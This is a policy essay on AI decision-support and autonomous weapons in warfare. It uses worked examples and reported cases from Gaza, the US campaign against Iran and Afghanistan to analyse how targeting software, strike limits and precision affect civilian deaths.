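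Mistakes in identifying targets and accepted bystander deaths can affect the death toll very differently. In a hypothetical case, software recommends 100 people as junior militants, but ten are civilians. The army attacks everyone on the list, and each strike kills as many bystanders as the limit allows.

| | Limit of 15 bystanders per strike | Limit of one bystander per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 100 recommendations are wrong | 1,510 civilian deaths | 110 civilian deaths |
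| The software leaves out the ten civilians | 1,350 civilian deaths | 90 civilian deaths |

Removing every mistake while keeping the higher limit would save 160 civilians, while lowering the limit would save 1,400. These numbers are not estimates of deaths in Gaza, because real strikes would often kill fewer people than the limit allows. But they show that even software that made no mistakes could leave most of the harm in place if commanders accept many deaths per target.

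The high limit is a policy, and an officer who applies it may understand the machine perfectly well. So may a commander who approves every recommendation knowing that 10% are wrong. That commander may well be violating the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions, but not because the AI was hard to understand.

AI can still affect the outcome, because permission to bomb any junior fighter has a limited effect if analysts can find only a few each week, but a far greater one if they have a list of tens of thousands. Some of the Post's sources argued that automation had enabled the higher tolerance for civilian deaths by making it easy to generate so many targets. The Jewish Press, citing two people familiar with the operation, reports that AI refilled the army's bank of targets fast enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. These accounts are plausible, but they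 do not show that Israel would have kept its old limits without the software. The limits changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which could have led commanders to accept more deaths anyway.

The military disputes that the tools made the war deadlier. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said an officer must approve every recommendation. Neither statement includes figures for how many recommendations officers rejected or how many approved ones were wrong.

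Other Israeli tools could lead commanders to misunderstand how many civilians are at risk. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the military apparently posted online by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data seemed to relate to systems that monitor people's movements through Gaza and project the civilian harm from attacks in particular areas. If such a system wrongly shows a district as empty when thousands of people are still there, a commander with a strict limit on civilian deaths could approve a strike that kills far more civilians than the limit allows. Better data or a drone's camera might correct that mistake, but a lower limit would not.

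### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines imagery and other data to help US forces identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that in earlier work by the army's 18th Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes, which used to take hours or days. US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

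Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that US forces reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials attributed much of the campaign's pace and scale to AI-enabled targeting, and use surged, according to Pentagon figures.

A targeting process can become faster without people thinking less about each target. Suppose staff once spent ten hours collecting information about a building and a commander spent ten minutes judging it. If software cuts the collection to five minutes, the whole process becomes about 40 times faster even though the commander still takes ten minutes. But if the commander also receives more proposals, each one may get less time. Judging 60 proposals a day at ten minutes each would take ten hours, and judging 600 in the same ten hours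 would leave one minute for each.

These accounts say that commanders still made the decisions, but not how long they spent on each target, what evidence they looked at or how many proposals they turned down. It is also unclear how often Claude's output affected the choice of target or munition. Without this information, the 20-person team could indicate either efficient staff work or very thin review.

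Human Rights Watch reports that some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran on too much reliance on AI, but it presents this as their view, not as the finding of an investigation. Maven's use in the campaign is not enough to establish that AI was to blame for a particular strike. Investigators would also need to know what Maven recommended, what the people reviewing the recommendation saw, and whether they would have chosen the same target without Maven. If an old database wrongly listed a school as a barracks, for example, a human analyst using the same database might have made the same mistake. AI could still have contributed by moving the entry through the process too quickly for anyone to check it.

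The speed of such a campaign raises a legal problem that the older cases mostly do not. The Patriot crew had a minute because a real missile would have arrived soon afterwards, but an army that plans to bomb a fixed building can often wait. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a fast AI-enabled method may not use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping feasible precautions. This argument is convincing for planned strikes but less so for a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes, because the enemy's movements then limit the time available.

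Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would probably shorten target lists and give reviewers more time, but it would not change how many civilian deaths commanders accept for each target. Limiting how many recommendations each reviewer handles would address the workload more directly, and an army could do that without giving up the software.

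Armies could also keep records like the Vincennes's tapes, which let investigators establish that the aircraft was climbing when the crew said it was diving. For an AI decision-support system, the record would contain the recommendation, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, how long approval took, and the limit on civilian deaths in force at the time. If a strike killed a family, investigators could tell whether the software had missed them, the reviewer had overlooked them, or a commander had known they were there and accepted their deaths.

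## Comparing AI weapons with the weapons and people they replace

To show that AI increases the risk to civilians, one must compare what an army did using AI with what it would have done otherwise. If investigators find that software led an army to bomb the wrong house, they still do not know whether the army would have killed fewer civilians without it. Officers using paper maps might have bombed the same house, or the whole street.

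### Three baselines

Without the AI weapon, an army might have a person aim a weapon over a working video link, use something older such as unguided artillery or a mine, or not attack at all.

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands outside a village. A searching munition with a classifier has a 10% chance of instead striking a lorry carrying three civilians. Its blast also kills 0.2 bystanders on average, so its expected toll is 0.5 deaths. A pilot with a working link and the same warhead would make that mistake 2% of the time, so the expected toll would be 0.26 deaths. An artillery barrage would kill four people on average.

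| What the commander would otherwise do | Expected civilian deaths | Effect of using the AI munition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire unguided artillery | 4 | 3.5 fewer deaths |
| Send a piloted drone with a working link | 0.26 | 0.24 more deaths |
| Not attack | 0 | 0.5 more deaths |

The last row counts only deaths from the attack. If the launcher survives, it may kill people elsewhere.

The right comparison is with the row that describes what the commander would have done without the munition. Two people who choose different rows could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether AI increases the risk. If jamming rules out the piloted drone and a barrage so close to the village would be unlawful, a law-abiding commander without the munition would have left the launcher alone.

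Whether an AI weapon makes fewer mistakes than an older autonomous weapon depends on the target. A munition that recognises military lorries would presumably kill fewer farmers than a mine on the same road. But a missile that homes in on one type of radar may already make so few mistakes that adding a classifier would mainly introduce new ones.

### The case that AI protects civilians

The United States told other governments in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". The passage, quoted in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, presents this as something state practice already demonstrates.

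The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) gives a fuller argument. More accurate weapons can reduce the number of bombs needed, and so the number that can miss. One of the paper's examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft attacked it with hundreds of sorties and bombs over seven years before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

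Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The paper mentions a missile then in development that was meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so a 10-pound charge reaches about 27% as far as a 500-pound one and covers about 7% of the area. Fragments can fly further than the blast, so the actual reduction in the area at risk may be smaller.

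These are good reasons to prefer guided weapons, but they have little bearing on machine learning. At Thanh Hoa, people chose the bridge and aimed the laser. The paper's more relevant examples are a bomb that can search for, classify and prioritise targets, and submunitions that look for armoured vehicles. But it compares the submunitions with unguided ones that scatter, not with a pilot who can see the target.

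Other defenders compare machines with soldiers. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official, who said of military robots in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

Roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2013 paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues that a robot can hold fire when a target is uncertain because it does not need to protect itself. It would not act out of anger or revenge. It may eventually have better sensors than people and combine sensor data faster. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to existing expectations, which Arkin thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

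Arkin argues that autonomous weapons should have to outperform human soldiers, whose record he calls dismal. He believes machines can meet that standard, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they did. In *Counterpoint*, he later suggested limiting them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states. Sparrow, who opposes these weapons on ethical grounds, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for them in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

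Some evidence supports Arkin's point about self-protection. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Larry Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, reports that troops in Afghanistan who fired in self-defence had often mistaken civilians for threats. In Iraq, shootings at checkpoints and around convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. A machine at a checkpoint could let a car come much closer before classifying it as a threat.

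But a soldier operating a gun by remote control could also let the car come closer, so this benefit comes from distance rather than AI. Distance does not guarantee restraint either, because crews who are in no danger can still kill many civilians. Common Dreams describes another study by Lewis, of strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, which found that drone strikes were about ten times more likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. This contradicted President Obama's claim that conventional airpower was less precise and likely to cause more casualties. The drones may have flown harder missions, so the gap does not prove that their crews were worse.

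### Software that looks for civilians

The most convincing proposals are for AI that helps people notice what they would otherwise miss. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the American research organisation CNA, identifies causes of past civilian deaths and suggests a tool to address each one.

- Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before a strike and fail to see someone walking towards it. Software could keep watching the wider area and raise an alert.
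- Analysts may estimate civilian harm days before the attack. Software could compare the old images with new ones and point out, say, three more cars outside the house.
- A surveillance crew can lose a fighter's car in traffic and then follow a similar one that belongs to a civilian. Software could warn that the vehicle has changed.
- An operator using an infrared camera may not see the colours of a red cross on a roof. Software could look for protective symbols in other images.

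These tools would mostly give people reasons to stop an attack, and a person would still decide. As with an abort rule, the software's mistakes would endanger few extra civilians unless the crew relied on it and stopped looking for civilians themselves.

The ICRC accepts that careful use of AI decision-support systems can help protect civilians, but adds that these systems depend on good data and cannot correct a targeting policy that is itself unlawful. They would only carry out such a policy faster and on a larger scale.

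Armies may not build tools like these. Lewis and Ilachinski see no armed forces seeking new capabilities in order to protect civilians. Conroy also thinks that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do, but is concerned about the lack of investment. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI for this purpose, and the department hired about 166 people to work on the wider effort. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the department has since abandoned the policies and eliminated the jobs.

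### How often people misidentify targets

Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken the civilians for the enemy. Commanders had assumed that the civilians were usually harmed because they were near a real target. Precision-guided bombs do not protect misidentified civilians, because they hit where the crew aims them. Lewis had already written in 2013 that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties there, yet had received less attention than collateral damage. Crootof cites the same figure, so these accounts rest largely on the same research.

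The figures from Iraq and Syria are quite different. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) compares more than 1,300 US military assessments of air strikes there between 2014 and 2018 with New York Times reporting from places the strikes hit. Khan had obtained the assessments through a lawsuit.

| Factor in the civilian harm | Cases that the military accepted | Sites that reporters visited |
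|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% |

Failure to detect civilians accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites that reporters visited. These sites may not have been typical, but the military's percentages are probably too low, because its investigators worked mostly from video and visited the scene in only one of the cases in the records. The higher share of misidentification in Afghanistan may reflect the number of troops there who fired in self-defence.

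These percentages are shares of the incidents in which civilians were harmed. They leave out strikes that harmed no civilians, so they don't show how often people misidentify targets. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, and half of those that harm civilians involve misidentification. If 20 strikes harm civilians, its crews misidentified the target in 1% of all strikes. If 200 do, the rate is 10%. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would have five times the crews' error rate in the first case and half their error rate in the second.

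A direct comparison would count the civilians harmed in similar strikes with and without AI. The 2018 American paper, Arkin, and Lewis and Ilachinski explain how AI could reduce harm, but none reports such a count. Armed forces may have made one and kept it secret. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments with software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross, but recognising these symbols is only a small part of reducing civilian harm.

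Armed forces could get better evidence on whether alerting tools help crews notice civilians, without risking anyone's life. They could show crews video recorded before past strikes, including some in which investigators later confirmed that civilians were present, and give half of the crews an alerting tool. The difference in how many civilians the two groups noticed would measure the tool's benefit. The test would not cover people sheltering indoors, who do not appear in the video. Hathaway and Khan describe one target for which the military had recorded only a minute of video before and after the strike, and software cannot detect civilians who were never filmed.

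The comparison should also include people who work under better procedures. In Afghanistan, new guidance based on Lewis's research helped to reduce civilian harm by 20% within a year, without AI. Lewis found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness or increase in friendly casualties. If an AI tool also reduced harm by 20%, an army that had never tried the guidance could not claim that it needed the tool to protect civilians.

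### When more accurate strikes kill more people

Even if AI makes each strike safer, it may allow many more strikes. Suppose people find enough targets for 100 strikes and are wrong about 10% of them. If AI cuts the error rate to 5% but lets the army carry out 1,000 strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 50.

| | Strikes | Error rate | Wrong strikes | Right strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
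| People alone | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| AI, same number of strikes | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| AI, ten times as many strikes | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |

Halving the error rate reduces the number of wrong strikes only if the number of strikes less than doubles. Crootof argues more generally that AI increases both the number of targets one operator can engage and the effect of mistakes.

A defender of AI could reply that the army in the last row has also hit 950 real targets instead of 90. If it needed to destroy 900 to win, people alone would have needed 1,000 strikes and made 100 mistakes. With AI, the army would need about 947 strikes and make 47 mistakes. The scale argument therefore depends on what was limiting the number of strikes. AI would save lives if the army would have worked through a fixed list of targets anyway, but could lead to more deaths if the army had been running out of targets.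 The disputed accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza describe an army that had been running out of targets.

International humanitarian law requires each attack to be judged separately and sets no limit on civilian deaths across a whole war, so it does not settle this comparison. AI could therefore make every attack easier to justify while total deaths rise.

Weapons that run the same software share its mistakes. Human crews would mistake some water tankers for fuel tankers, but 1,000 munitions with a classifier that makes this mistake could destroy most of a district's water tankers in a day. Their average error rate across all vehicles could still look low. Once someone finds the fault, a single update can correct every munition, whereas an army has to retrain its crews. But anyone is unlikely to notice the fault if investigators rarely visit the places the army has bombed.

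Precision can also make new targets acceptable. Hathaway and Khan found that in the war against the Islamic State, targeting staff reworked planned strikes, sometimes by choosing smaller weapons, until estimated civilian harm was low enough for the strikes to be "executable". The official estimate for one such strike, on a car-bomb factory in Iraq, was zero civilian deaths, but explosives stored there blew up and as many as 70 civilians died.

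Suppose an air force rejects any strike that it expects to kill more than five civilians. A large bomb on a certain building would kill 12, so the air force would reject that strike. A smaller, more accurate bomb would kill four, so the air force approves it. That is eight fewer deaths than the large bomb would have caused, but the air force would not have used the large bomb, so having the smaller one leads to four more deaths. The American strikes did not depend on AI, but AI that improved aim or lowered harm estimates could have the same effect.

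The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, points out that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare. It says that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. This devastation does not show that the technology made things worse, since nobody knows how the same armies would have fought with older weapons. But it is a fair reply to the claim that state practice has already demonstrated the benefits.

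### Less harm with less understanding

A weapon can harm fewer civilians than the one it replaces even if its user understands it less well. Suppose a commander correctly estimates that an artillery barrage would kill ten civilians. The same commander misjudges an AI munition's classifier and expects the munition to kill one civilian, when the correct estimate is three. The munition is much safer for civilians than the artillery, but the commander has underestimated its harm by two-thirds.

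Whether that misjudgement matters depends on the value of the target. If a reasonable commander would accept 12 deaths to destroy it, the munition is the right choice under either estimate. If the limit is two, the commander will correctly reject the artillery but wrongly approve the munition, which can be expected to kill three people.

The legal test concerns the commander's judgement, so the munition's advantage over artillery would not excuse that attack. If thorough tests in similar conditions had supported the estimate of one death, the commander may have acted lawfully even though the estimate was wrong. The commander probably acted unlawfully if the estimate came from a brochure or from tests in a desert.

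People's mistakes are hard to foresee too. For years, American commanders in Afghanistan misunderstood how their own troops were harming civilians, so their early attempts to reduce the harm failed. A commander who already understands a crew poorly may be no worse informed after replacing it with a poorly understood AI munition.
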